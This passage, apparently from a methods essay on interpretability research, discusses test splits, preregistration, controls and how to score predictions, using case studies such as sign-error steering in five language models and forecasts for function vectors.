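They didn't use a separate set of prompts for another part of the study. To find the head that most suppresses the repeated name at the end of training, they replaced each head in turn and chose the one whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. In the official 160M model the drop was 2.66 logits, and they note that this way of choosing the head affects the figure. Luck probably contributed little to an effect of that size. They also ran a test that doesn't reuse the selection measurement, in which copying that head's final weights into the early model raised the logit difference from −0.753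 to +0.849.

### A test split with limits in the code

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked whether a model draws on the cause of its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations seldom mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then edited the model's internal representation of the expert's choice and measured the change in its prediction for the first word of the explanation, scaled so that 1 is the change from naming a different option in the prompt.

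A hash function divided the 2,116 questions into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for testing. A hash turns a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text, so the researcher can't move an inconvenient question to another set. (Hashing whole prompts does nothing about near-duplicates. For the Alice-and-Bob task, it would be better to hash the names and the templates separately.)

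Eftekharizadeh used the development questions to choose the layer from which a linear model best reconstructed the expert's choice. Selecting the layer without using the effects of the edits avoided double dipping. The first method, which used a single direction for all the options, failed on the development questions, so Eftekharizadeh replaced it with one that used a separate direction for each pair of options. This was a proper use of a development set, but a failure on the test set would not have justified the same change.

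The code enforced part of the plan by running the test only on an explicit command, refusing to repeat a completed random seed, and blocking further runs after the three planned seeds. The plan also fixed the sample size for the first model in advance. The experiment needed 154 usable questions, and an eighth of the development questions had been unusable, so the plan called for 154 ÷ 0.875 = 176, rounded up to 200. It ruled out adding questions later, which guards against adding them until the result looks good.

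An edit passed only if it had a clear effect, a control direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced less than half of that effect, and it met further conditions, including a second control. Qwen3-1.7B showed no clear effect. Qwen3-8B showed an effect of about 0.0001, which failed the comparison with the controls. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect, 0.0028, but the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of it. Llama-3.2-1B passed with one of two kinds of edit, with an effect of 0.0005, but the edits in that comparison were about three to twelve times as large as the control edits, which may explain the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments did not establish that explanations use the cause, since the models could use it in ways these edits don't reach.

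The 1B model also shows why the test split was useful. Erasing the representation had an effect of +0.0018 on the selection questions, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0035, but an effect of −0.0006 on the test questions, with an interval that included zero. Anyone who had stopped at the selection split could have reported a small but statistically significant effect. The test still covers only new questions of familiar kinds, because every category appears in all three splits.

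### A failed check and a narrower claim

An intervention can't reveal much about how a model does a task if the model can't do the task. Researchers therefore often set a stop rule, which says to abandon the run if the unmodified model's accuracy is below a chosen minimum. Erramilli set such a rule in *ObserverBench* for a copying task in Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt lists three pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeats one key, such as B. The model should then favour "blue" over the other two colours. The rule required this on at least 95% of prompts, but the model did it on only 92.97%, so the run stopped before anyone opened the attention or ablation results.

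Erramilli then wrote a second plan that kept the threshold but restricted the study to eligible prompts, on which the model already chooses the right value and assigns it at least four times the average probability of the other two. This narrowed the claim, and the old check no longer applied because accuracy on eligible prompts is 100% by definition. The change was legitimate because it came before any ablation result, so it couldn't have been designed to favour one, and because the report discloses the first failure.

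The new plan assigned 3,072 fresh prompts to separate banks before running the model on them. Of these, 2,612 were eligible, and hash order picked 1,536 to serve as reference, discovery, head-fitting, confirmation, calibration and final test prompts. The first steps went as follows:

1. On the discovery prompts, rank all 784 heads by how much more they attend to the right value than to the others.
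2. On the head-fitting prompts, ablate each of the top 32 and choose eight, with no more than two from any layer.
3. On 256 confirmation prompts, ablate the eight together and compare them with eight matched heads from the same layers.

Intervening on the chosen heads cut the right value's lead by 3.454 logits, compared with 0.170 for the matched heads. The filter keeps only prompts where this lead is large, so general damage to the model could shrink it. The comparison also addresses this problem, because the matched heads were tested on the same prompts and had little effect.

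Erramilli separated the interventions as well as the prompts. Eight heads can be ablated in 256 combinations, including ablating none. Erramilli used half of these combinations to fit formulas for the effect and tested the formulas on the other half with different prompts. A formula that adds up single-head effects was off by 0.121 logits on average, and including terms for pairs of heads reduced this to 0.040. A formula can also be used to choose which combination to ablate to reach a target effect. Predicting the average distance from the target directly led to misses 8.9% smaller than predicting the average effect, though the two methods tied on the largest of three targets.

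Because of the filter, the experiment shows only which heads support a preference among three listed values when the model already has that preference. It provides little evidence about what the model would write, since on unfiltered prompts the right value was Qwen's top prediction out of its whole vocabulary only 24.45% of the time. Every prompt also follows one of four layouts, so the test covers new strings of words only in familiar layouts.

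How many prompts a filter removes depends on how it defines a correct answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports that Llama-3.1 8B's top prediction is the right name on 69% of the benchmark's indirect-object prompts. When only the candidate names are compared, the model is right on 100%. A filter based on the top prediction would discard nearly a third of these prompts, while one based on the logit difference between the names would discard almost none. A forecast about the logit difference should use the logit-difference filter. The record should also give the number of prompts before and after filtering, so readers can see how much of the task the result covers.

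### A private test set

A researcher who has the test prompts can run them early. Mueller and colleagues prevent this by keeping one test set private. For indirect object identification, they divided 43 templates and several hundred names, objects and places into four non-overlapping groups. They generated 10,000 prompts from each group to make separate training, validation, public test and private test sets. Users submit a circuit, or the location of features they think represent some variable, and the benchmark runs the evaluation.

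Keeping the test set private prevents users from tuning a method on the final prompts, or choosing an ablation or metric that makes their result look better. A circuit that works only for particular names should also lose accuracy on the private set, whose names and objects appear in none of the public sets. The benchmark scores how well a method locates components, but it doesn't require users to predict the sign of an effect in advance, and hidden prompts can't test a hypothesis that would fit any result.

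Private sets also become less reliable with use, because every published score reveals some information about the prompts. Suppose 20 submitted methods are all equally good, and each is right 80% of the time. On one of the benchmark's multiple-choice tasks, the private set has only 50 questions, so the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores would be about 1.87 standard errors too high, or roughly 91%. With 10,000 prompts, the best score would be less than 81%. Real submissions resemble each other, so the inflation would be smaller, but users who keep revising a method in response to its score can increase it.

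The same thing happens to a single researcher who revises a hypothesis after each failure and returns to the same test prompts. One solution is to prepare several test sets at the start and open one for each new version of the hypothesis. Once opened, a set becomes development material. However, each set has fewer prompts, which makes its results less precise. Dividing 600 independent prompts into five equal sets makes the standard error in each about 2.2 times as large as it would be for all 600, so the final test should usually get the largest share.

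### Cross-fitting or new prompts

Cross-fitting lets every prompt serve for both selection and measurement. The researcher divides the prompts into, say, five groups, selects a head using four of them, measures its effect on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been held out once. In each round, the head's effect is measured only on prompts that weren't used to select it. Eftekharizadeh used cross-fitting within the test split, deriving the direction for each question from the four groups that didn't contain it.

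Cross-fitting works only if a fixed program selects the heads. A person who has looked at all five groups can't choose a hypothesis using only some of them, so cross-fitting can't correct for a hypothesis that someone formed by reading through the prompts. The prompts must also be grouped by template and name, or information will leak between groups as it does in a random split. The program may also select different heads for different groups. If it selects head 9.9 four times and head 10.0 once, the average effect describes the selection procedure rather than either head. "Head 9.9 copies the unrepeated name" is a claim about one head, so testing it requires an ordinary test set.

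For a task built from templates, writing new prompts is usually better because it takes so little effort. Prompts written after the lock can't have influenced the hypothesis. The record still has to specify how to write them, since a researcher who knows which sentences tend to work could choose easy ones, even without meaning to. Cross-fitting is more useful when the claim concerns a fixed collection, such as past exam questions or real film reviews, because newly written imitations may differ from the originals in ways that matter.

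Wording can change some results much more than others. Dahiya and Blondin wrote sentences by hand with more varied grammar and kept 34 that met their requirements. At its worst point, the official 160M model favoured the right name on 2.9% of these, compared with 31.7% of the template sentences. Replacing the model's activations at the second mention of the repeated name raised the logit difference by about the same amount on both sets, 0.882 and 0.953. A forecast based on the template sentences would therefore have predicted the intervention's effect on the new sentences well, but not the model's accuracy.

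### Other models and other tasks

More test prompts give a more precise answer about one model on one kind of prompt, but they don't show what another model would do. Dahiya and Blondin's two 160M models have the same architecture, but the effects of their frozen heads were 0.804 and 0.180. Results can also change within one model during training. At later points in training, the same frozen heads had a much smaller effect that was no longer consistently positive.

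For a claim about language models in general, each model is closer to a single observation, however many prompts it receives, so the test set should be models on which nobody has tried the intervention. Tasks should be held out too. Qwen's eight heads help it recall a value from a short list, but whether they help in ordinary prose needs a separate prediction. A prediction for a new model must also specify how to find the head, because heads with the same number, such as 9.9, can have unrelated functions in separately trained models.

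## A preregistered study in full: sign errors in five language models

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) asked which layers make a model write a minus where a plus belongs, or the reverse, in otherwise correct maths. They made separate predictions for each of five open models: Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. They used signed forecasts, close comparison cases and separate test problems. They also forecast that editing those layers would change many of the wrong signs in some models but almost none in Phi-4.

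### One wrong sign

The first task was to calculate the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, a single number that depends on all 16 entries. The usual method multiplies each entry in the first row by the determinant of a smaller matrix, then combines the four products with alternating signs: plus, minus, plus, minus. In one case, Qwen wrote

$$-3\cdot\det(A_{11}) - (-4)\cdot\det(A_{12}) - (-4)\cdot\det(A_{13}) - (-3)\cdot\det(A_{14})$$

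The sign before the third product should be a plus. Qwen did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and got 323 instead of 83.

The second task was integration by parts, a calculus method that rewrites an integral as a product minus an easier integral. A typical error is to expand $x^2e^x - 2(xe^x - e^x)$ and end with $-2e^x$ instead of $+2e^x$.

The study takes its definition of a sign error from *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026), an earlier benchmark by the same researchers. A solution has a sign error if its first wrong value has the right size but the wrong sign. Language models do most of the classifying. In *LinAlg-Bench*, their labels matched human labels for 92.6% of 593 responses, so some cases in the new study are probably mislabelled.

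From 18,145 solutions, Agarwal and colleagues obtained 1,528 usable sign errors and added 1,725 correct solutions for comparison. They used 1,000 of these cases for discovery and held out the other 2,253. The two sets came from separate batches of problems. The researchers removed any matrix that appeared in both, which eliminated 59 of Qwen's 206 held-out errors. But both batches contain the same kinds of problem, so the test covers new numbers and formulas but not new kinds of maths.

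### The sign lead and the edit

The researchers replayed each solution exactly as the model had written it, up to the token before the sign. There they measured the sign lead:

$$\text{lead} = \text{logit}(\text{written sign}) - \text{logit}(\text{other sign})$$

This is a logit difference whose first contrast token is whichever sign the model wrote. A negative intervention effect means that the edit moved the model away from its own choice, and the sign flips if the lead drops below zero. (One appendix describes the lead as the gap between the correct sign and the written one. That gap would be zero for every correct solution, so the results must use the definition above.)

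They converted the residual stream into logits after every layer to find where the lead arises. Among errors with a final lead of at least 2 logits, 70% to 100% had their largest lead in the last quarter of the network, depending on the model and task. They then used direct logit attribution to choose a few late layers in each model whose MLPs contributed most to the written sign's lead.

The edit uses a direction $\hat d$, calculated by subtracting the output weights for "+" from those for "−" and rescaling the result. The output $h$ of each chosen layer becomes

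$$h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

where $h\cdot\hat d$ is how far the layer pushes towards minus and $\alpha$ is the dose. A dose of 1 removes the push. A dose of 3, used for most of the main results, replaces it with a push twice as strong in the opposite direction. Agarwal and colleagues call this "minus-removal", but when a layer favours plus, the same formula pushes the model towards minus.

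### Six predictions for each model

The researchers wrote a plan for each model and locked it with a dated entry in the version-control system Git before computing that model's held-out results. Every plan had six predictions with numerical pass bars:

| Prediction | Example of a pass bar | Held-out result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The wrong sign takes the lead late | Qwen: the lead peaks at layer 60 of 80 or later in at least 60% of determinant errors | 61.2%, confirmed |
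| 2. The chosen layers push towards the written sign | Llama: average contribution above 0 at layers 77 and 79 | 1.07 and 1.72, confirmed |
| 3. One direction separates minus from plus | Llama: at least 70% of minus–plus pairs in the predicted order at layer 79 | 80.1%, confirmed |
| 4. Removing the direction lowers the lead | Gemma: average change of −1.5 or lower, and at least 30% of cases beat random sets of layers | −1.24 and 26.2%, near-miss |
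| 5. The signal also affects correct answers | Mistral: a dose of 3 breaks at least 40% of them | 73.8%, confirmed |
| 6. Steering flips errors and a random direction does not | Gemma: at least 5% flip at a dose of 3, with an average control effect within 0.5 logits of zero | 27.3% and about 0, confirmed |

The headings were the same for every model, but the tests under them differed, so the results are not five repetitions of the same six experiments. Mistral's fifth prediction required at least 40% of correct answers to break, whereas Llama's required no more than 5% to break. Phi's fifth test used errors instead of correct answers. These differences made some forecasts more specific, since a result that confirmed Mistral's prediction would have refuted Llama's.

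Three of the six predictions for Phi were that interventions would fail. Ablating the two chosen layers together would lower the lead by no more than 1 logit on average, editing either layer alone would flip no more than 10% of errors, and editing both would also flip no more than 10%. All three predictions held. The ablation lowered the lead by 0.19 logits, editing single layers flipped 0% and 2.7% of errors, and editing both flipped 4.1%.

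The pass bars also drew on the discovery data, in which the two-layer edit flipped only 1 of Phi's 51 wrong minus signs in determinants. The forecast therefore tested whether Phi's resistance to the edit would extend to new problems. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have deduced that resistance from the circuit alone.

### The scorecard

| Model | Confirmed | Near-miss | Miss | Not scored |
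|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The unscored prediction is Gemma's fifth. The researchers withdrew its passing threshold on the day they registered it, before taking any measurements. Mistral narrowly missed the timing prediction, since the lead peaked late enough in 55.7% of integration errors and the threshold was 60%.

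The third prediction was the one that failed for Qwen. In their plan, Agarwal and colleagues predicted that at layers 75 and 78, cases with a written minus would score lower along the sign direction than cases with a written plus, but the minus cases scored higher. The predicted order appeared only at layer 79. Under the paper's definition of the direction, minus cases should score higher, as the researchers predicted for Mistral. In one place they attribute the failure to a reversed sign convention, and in another they treat it as a finding about redundant layers. If the first explanation is right, the failure is evidence of a mistake in the plan and shows little about Qwen.

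The labels are also inconsistent. Gemma's third prediction failed in the same way as Qwen's, with the order reversed at the two main layers, but Gemma's counts as a near-miss and Qwen's as an outright miss. Phi's timing prediction reached 92.2% on integration, short of the 95% bar, much as Mistral's fell short, but Phi's counts as confirmed because its plan included a rule for pooling the two tasks. Relabelling Gemma's result would give two outright misses and leave the 23 successes unchanged. Treating Phi like Mistral would reduce the successes to 22.

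### Wrong and right, minus and plus

If the edit changes wrong minus signs to plus signs, it might be repairing errors, or it might be removing minus signs whether or not they are wrong. To tell these apart, Agarwal and colleagues applied the same edit at the same dose to four groups, with correct answers serving as hard negatives. Llama's determinant results were as follows:

| Group | If the edit repairs errors | If the edit removes minus signs | Signs that changed |
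|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong minus | Changes | Changes | 42 of 121 (35%) |
| Wrong plus | Changes | Stays | 29 of 68 (43%) |
| Right minus | Stays | Changes | 131 of 138 (95%) |
| Right plus | Stays | Stays | 0 of 72 (0%) |

The third row rules out the explanation that the edit repairs sign errors. The edit changed nearly every correct minus, and it was far more likely to change a correct minus than to fix a wrong one. Nine of the 42 flips in the first row also changed a sign that was already correct, so some of the signs in the "wrong minus" group were evidently right.

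In the second row, 29 wrong pluses became minuses, so the edit doesn't only remove minus signs. One explanation, based on the formula, is that Llama's layer 79 tends to strengthen whichever sign the model is about to write, so it pushes towards plus in these cases and the edit reverses that push. But this doesn't explain why all 72 correct pluses survived, since layer 79 pushes towards plus on those too. The safest description is that the edit works against the sign signal in these layers, damages minus signs most, and doesn't distinguish correct signs from wrong ones.

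Qwen's results fit minus removal better. The edit changed 11 of its 39 wrong minuses and 66 of its 159 correct ones, but none of its 133 pluses, right or wrong. In Mistral, the edit also made 42 of 53 correct pluses wrong, so it was not specific to minus signs.

Agarwal and colleagues explain these patterns with two kinds of layer. A "stamp" pushes the model towards a minus regardless of which sign it is about to write, and an "amplifier" strengthens the sign already chosen. They suggest that stamps are easier to steer than amplifiers. Llama is their clearest amplifier, but the edit flipped 13 of its 14 held-out wrong minuses in integration, the highest rate in the study. The four groups help show what the edit does in each model, but they don't support this rule for predicting which models will respond.

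All of these results concern a single token. At high doses, the models often failed to reach a readable final answer when they wrote out the rest of the solution, so the researchers could not test at scale whether flipping a sign corrects the answer.

### The random-direction control

To check for general damage to the models, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the edit with a random direction of the same size. This random edit flipped 1 of 923 wrong minuses across the five models and both tasks. It broke no correct answers in 5,100 runs, which include repeats of the same cases at different doses.

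The control rules out general disturbance from an edit of that size, but it is an easy test to pass. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any chosen one. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured the cosine between random directions and its steering direction in Qwen3-14B, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, and found a standard deviation of only 0.014. A random push would therefore have around 1% of the direct effect on the sign lead that a push of the same size along the sign direction has, even if the sign direction had no special role in the model's reasoning.

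Luo and colleagues also built harder controls from the same data as their steering direction by randomly swapping the positive and negative examples within pairs. None of 320 random directions had as large an average effect as the real one, but 4 of 320 harder controls had a larger effect. All four had cosines above 0.80 with the real direction, so they were nearly copies of it. A good control for the sign study would be somewhere between a random direction and a near copy, such as a direction built from the output weights of two other symbols that often appear in the same place.

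The sign direction comes directly from the output weights for "−" and "+", so an edit along it could change which symbol the model prints without changing how it works out the sign. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found a similar problem in multiple-choice questions about social norms. They made a steering direction from questions where, for example, C meant "expected", then reassigned the letters. In one arrangement, steering raised the score for the original letter by 3.00 relative to its rival, while the score for the intended meaning fell by 0.33. On another dataset, steering followed the meaning more than the letter. A comparable test for sign errors would have the models write "plus" and "minus" as words.

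### What it means that Phi resisted

Phi's signs rarely changed, but its logits did. The table shows the effect of a dose of 3 on held-out wrong minuses in determinants:

| Model | Average change in the sign lead | Signs that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | −8.96 | 5 of 122 (4%) |
| Qwen | −8.14 | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Gemma | −5.37 | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Llama | −4.52 | 42 of 121 (35%) |
| Mistral | −1.00 | 39 of 114 (34%) |

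Phi had the largest intervention effect, but its signs mostly stayed the same because its leads were so large to begin with. Its median lead on discovery errors in determinants was 17.8 logits, compared with 0.5 to 3 for Mistral's batches. The edit cut Phi's lead roughly in half, which is rarely enough to change a sign. The only two discovery cases that flipped, one on each task, had the two smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75 logits.

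The forecast that few signs would flip was correct, and so is the narrower conclusion that you can't tell how hard a sign is to change from where it appears. The edit did affect Phi, though. When later exploratory tests increased the dose to match each case's lead, 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors flipped.

The evidence that Phi's circuit is well located is also weaker than it seems. It consists of a late peak in the sign lead and the credit that attribution assigns to late layers. When Agarwal and colleagues ablated the sign component in the five identified layers together, the lead on held-out determinants fell by 0.19 logits, compared with an average of 2.70 for random sets of five layers. They make no claim about which single components matter in Phi. The layers they steered, 37 and 39, account for only 19% of the credit that attribution gives to MLPs for pushing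 towards the written sign on determinants. Phi may therefore show not only that a located circuit can be hard to steer, but also that a late peak is a poor way to locate one.

### How much the 23 confirmations show

Some predictions had very low thresholds for success. Llama's second prediction required only a positive average contribution from layers chosen because their contributions were large on discovery data. It could still have failed, since Gemma's layer 58 had a negative average on held-out errors. Llama's measured values, 1.07 and 1.72, are well above zero, so the conclusion that its layers push towards the written sign doesn't depend on the low threshold. Qwen's timing result is less secure, because it passed with 90 of 147 cases and would have failed with 88.

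Several predictions also overlap. If a layer pushes towards the written sign, subtracting that push should lower the lead unless later layers compensate. So if the second prediction holds, the negative effect in the fourth is very likely. The size of the effect was harder to predict. Llama's layer 79 contributed 1.72 logits on average, but removing its sign component lowered the lead by only 0.86. Predicting a drop of about half the direct contribution would have been much more informative than predicting only that the effect would be negative.

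The pass bars for two opposite predictions overlapped. The prediction that steering would work on Gemma required at least 5% of errors to flip, and the prediction that Phi would resist steering allowed up to 10%, so a rate of 7% in both models would have confirmed both. The actual rates were 27.3% for Gemma and 4.1% for Phi, far enough apart that the contrast holds.

The 23 successes include Llama's sixth prediction, which the researchers label exploratory because they added the steering test after locking the original plan. Without it, the count is 22 of 28. Llama's strong response in integration doesn't depend on this prediction, because that task had a separate plan. The results met 11 of that plan's 12 bars and aren't included in the 23.

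The plans were not independent either. The researchers locked the determinant plans for Llama and Qwen on 31 August, Gemma's on 13 September, Mistral's on 14 September and Phi's on 15 September, and they used lessons from the earlier models to set later bars. Each plan still made predictions about problems on which nobody had measured that model's internal activity. But every model had its own discovery data, so the study doesn't show how well the researchers could predict results for a model they had never examined.

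Many of the headline figures combine discovery and held-out cases. For wrong minuses, this makes little difference. Mistral's flip rate in integration is 76% with both sets and 70% with held-out cases alone, while Llama's rises from 81% to 93%. Llama's result for correct minuses in determinants also persists in the held-out cases, where the edit broke 74 of 76 answers. For Gemma, the edit broke 4 of 33 correct minuses in the discovery set and 70 of 93 in the held-out set, so the combined rate of 59% describes neither set. The gap may exist because the discovery answers were selected to help find the layers.

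The most serious problem is that Agarwal and colleagues give two accounts of which Gemma layers their plan named. In the main text, they say they froze layers 58 and 60. In the preregistration appendix, they say they froze 55 and 58, and that held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. The second account fits their selection rule better, since layer 55 had the highest attribution score on Gemma's discovery errors. They blame the frozen layers for Gemma's four near-misses.

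Gemma's only confirmed prediction is affected too. The scorecard lists 18 flipped errors in determinants, supposedly from the frozen layers. The detailed results for layers 58 and 60 also total 18 (17 wrong minuses and one wrong plus), so both figures probably come from the same run. If the researchers chose those layers using held-out data, Gemma's steering result is exploratory, and the contrast between Phi and the other models would depend on Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The contrast is still large for Llama and Mistral but less certain for Qwen, which has only 25 held-out wrong minuses per task.

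Leaving out the steering results for Gemma and Llama, and counting Phi's timing prediction as a near-miss, would lower the confirmation rate slightly, from 79% to 74% (20 of 27). Both rates give the prediction that Llama's contribution would be above zero the same weight as the prediction about Phi's resistance, which was much easier to get wrong.

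## Other preregistered studies and how their predictions fared

The sign-error researchers confirmed about three-quarters of their predictions. Other researchers who preregistered predictions about models got more mixed results, and several had to decide how to handle a failed hypothesis.

In 2023, a team used an early form of preregistration while studying a network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. Before publishing their findings, the team asked readers to post probabilities for a list of statements. One was that the team could edit the network's activations so that the mouse reached the cheese at least 90% less often, but reached the corner no more than 25% less often. Team members also recorded their own predictions during the project and promised to publish the results however they turned out.

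Only the readers made their predictions without knowing any results, because the team had already finished its first round of experiments. Some statements were also hard to score. One was that the team would conclude that the network combines a cheese-seeking policy with a corner-seeking one, so its score depended on the team's own judgement. The later studies mostly used numerical thresholds.

### Twelve forecasts that were all too low

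*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which are steering directions for whole tasks, such as giving a word's antonym. Nadaf computed each vector by taking a model's average activations on prompts with five worked examples of the task and subtracting its average activations on prompts with no examples. Adding the vector to the residual stream can make the model do the task without seeing any examples.

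Before running any model, Nadaf predicted an accuracy range for each of 12 tasks. The results below are averages over six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Task | Predicted accuracy | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.45–0.60 | 0.813 |
| Synonym | 0.20–0.40 | 0.434 |
| Category of a thing | 0.25–0.45 | 0.508 |
| Capital of a country | 0.40–0.65 | 0.667 |
| English to Spanish | 0.25–0.50 | 0.856 |
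| Colour of an object | 0.30–0.55 | 0.573 |
| Past tense | 0.35–0.55 | 0.914 |
| Plural | 0.30–0.50 | 0.958 |
| Word in capital letters | 0.00–0.05 | 0.473 |
| First letter of a word | 0.05–0.20 | 0.632 |
| Word spelled backwards | 0.00–0.08 | 0.126 |
| Opposite sentiment | 0.00–0.05 | 0.112 |

All 12 averages were above their predicted ranges. Nadaf labels six predictions falsified and six partially confirmed, but a result outside the range is a miss. The average for opposite sentiment, which Nadaf counts as partially confirmed, was more than twice the upper limit.

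The capital-letters task was meant to be a negative control, a task on which steering should fail. Testing the models with five worked examples in the prompt could have shown that it was a poor choice. In that test, the Llama and Gemma models got 86% to 100% of the words right, while the Mistral models got 8%. Steering followed the same pattern, with 41% to 87% on Llama and Gemma and 3% to 9% on Mistral. The same test would not have helped with first letters, where steering did better than worked examples on every model.

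The forecasts also left out two things that affect the result, one of which was the model. On the category task, accuracy ranged from 0.085 to 0.902 across the six models, so no single narrow range could have covered them all. Of the 72 separate results in Nadaf's tables, 12 fell within the predicted range, 56 were above it and 4 were below.

The other was the choice of settings. Nadaf tried many combinations of layer and steering strength and reported the best accuracy for each template, measured on 50 prompts. If every setting had a true accuracy of 5%, the best of 100 independent settings would score about 14%, so a forecast of the best result needs a higher range than a forecast of a typical one. Selecting the best setting can't explain an accuracy of 0.958 on plurals, but it may have contributed to the misses on the two hardest tasks.

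Nadaf's main hypothesis is harder to score because the abstract and the introduction give opposite predictions. It concerned the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate layer to see whether the answer is readable there. The abstract says the lens was expected to fail wherever steering fails, but the introduction says the expected result was cases where steering fails and the lens still finds the answer.

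Among the 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf counts 3 where the lens finds something but steering fails, and 10 where steering works but the lens finds nothing. Nadaf concludes that the data reversed the prediction. But the count doesn't follow the paper's own rule, under which steering succeeds if its average accuracy across templates is above 10%. Ten combinations fall short of that, and the count treats only four of them as failures. Applying the rule to the published averages gives 8 cases against 9, a difference too small to call a reversal.

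### When a prediction can't be scored

*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) studied a small language model that learned a rule during training and then lost it. The model first learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", and by step 925 it chose correctly on 94% of such test items. By step 3,500 of 4,400 it had gone back to "he", the more common pronoun in its training text. Li and Sreedhar preregistered 42 predictions about which rules a model would keep, what would change inside it, and how edits to the training text would affect the outcome. Of these, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored.

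Li and Sreedhar fixed two kinds of check in advance and did not score a prediction if the experiment failed either one. The first kind tested the measurement. They measured the logit difference between "she" and "he" on prompts with a girl's name, but rejected this measure for any run in which the difference never reached 0.5. The model in such a run had never clearly preferred "she", so the measure could not show it losing that preference. The second kind tested the intervention. If an edit to the training text also damaged unrelated grammatical rules, they did not count predictions about that edit.

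The second check made two apparently successful predictions unscoreable. In one experiment, the researchers changed "she" to "he" in 64.5% of the places where it supported the rule. As predicted, all three training runs lost the rule and the average logit difference became negative. But two of the runs also lost the rule for choosing between "a" and "an", so the edit might have done more general damage.

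The unscoreable category is useful because a broken instrument gives no evidence for or against the hypothesis. It could also hide failures if researchers decided what was unscoreable after seeing the results, so readers need the number of unscoreable predictions as well as the hit rate. Li and Sreedhar got 65% of their scored predictions right. Including the eight unscoreable predictions would put the rate between 52%, if all eight had failed, and 71%, if all had passed.

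A test can also pass its checks but be unable to detect the predicted effect. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the tests that researchers use to score feature labels, including one in which a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. The software that builds this test marks more tokens in passages where the feature is inactive. Given the number of marks in the inactive passages, a rule that only counted marks had an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

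Another clue in the data is the position of the feature's strongest activation, which is usually at the centre of the passage. Chen preregistered a test of whether this changes which features get the best scores, and the verdict was "ranking harm not shown". To find out whether the test could have detected harm, Chen planted a similar clue in real data. The test detected no harm in any of 200 tries, even when every feature had the clue. But the planted clue barely changed the ranking, so there was little to detect. The verdict therefore doesn't show that the rankings are safe.

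### Predictions that held for the wrong reason

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, studied model merging, in which engineers add the weight changes from two specialised models to the model both came from. The two changes can interfere with each other. To measure this at a given layer, Zhu calculated

$$I = h_{AB} - h_A - h_B + h_0$$

where $h_{AB}$ is the merged model's activation, $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations with only one change, and $h_0$ is the original model's. If the two changes simply add up, $I$ is zero.

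The first version of the plan dates from 2 August 2026. Later versions added more predictions, each before the experiment it concerned. Of the 14 predictions in the original study, seven held, four failed and three were "split", which usually meant that the general claim was right but the number was wrong. For example, Zhu predicted that each layer would create 4% to 8% of the interference leaving it, with the rest carried over from earlier layers. Most of it was carried over, but the layer's own share averaged 12.6%.

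Zhu also recorded a confidence for every prediction. Ten of these are percentages, which add up to 6.0 expected successes. Five of the ten predictions held, four failed and one was split, so the percentages were about right overall. Zhu rated the other four predictions only as "high", and two of them held while two were split. Stating a confidence makes a miss easier to interpret, since it is unsurprising when a prediction with a 55% chance fails.

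Some successful predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Zhu predicted, with 60% confidence, that even unusual pairs of tasks would create about as much new interference per layer as other pairs, and the measurements matched. An audit then found that 75% to 90% of the measured interference was rounding error from low-precision arithmetic. Rounding error is much the same for every pair, so it probably explains why the prediction held. When Zhu recalculated the main conditions with higher precision, the interference differed between them by a factor of up to 3.4.

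Another successful prediction followed a failed one. Zhu had expected plain prompts to create more internal interference than the same prompts inside an instruction template, but the template created more in all three training seeds. Zhu then proposed that the template hides interference from the output, and preregistered a new prediction that removing $I$ would reduce the measured output interference much more on plain prompts. The reduction was about 13 times as large on plain prompts.

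But this measure divides the interference by the merge's total effect on the output, and the template made that total about 13 times larger. The absolute amount of interference removed was similar with and without the template. Zhu reports finding this in a later analysis. The prediction was correct, but mostly because the template increased the total effect.

### Three responses to a miss

After a failed prediction, researchers can abandon the hypothesis, narrow it and test the new version, or reinterpret the result without another test.

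A 2026 project tested the hypothesis that a small transformer's residual stream contains a fact only if the model needs that fact to predict the next token. Its author later narrowed the hypothesis and then abandoned most of it. The first test used paths through mazes, where predicting the next step requires the current position and the goal but not the starting cell. On 27 May, before training the model, the author predicted that a probe's accuracy at recovering the starting cell would be at most 0.10 higher for the trained model than for an untrained one. The actual difference was 0.152. A prediction that the maze model would encode distance also failed.

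The author then proposed that attention also copies facts from particular places in the input, whether or not they are useful. On 31 May, the author locked two predictions about logs of requests to a web server. The first was that a probe would recover the size of the first request, which has a fixed place in the input. The second was that a probe would not recover a running count of large responses, which the model would have to compute and doesn't need. The first prediction held, with a gap of 0.168. The second failed, with a gap of 0.29, or 0.22 after controlling for position in the log.

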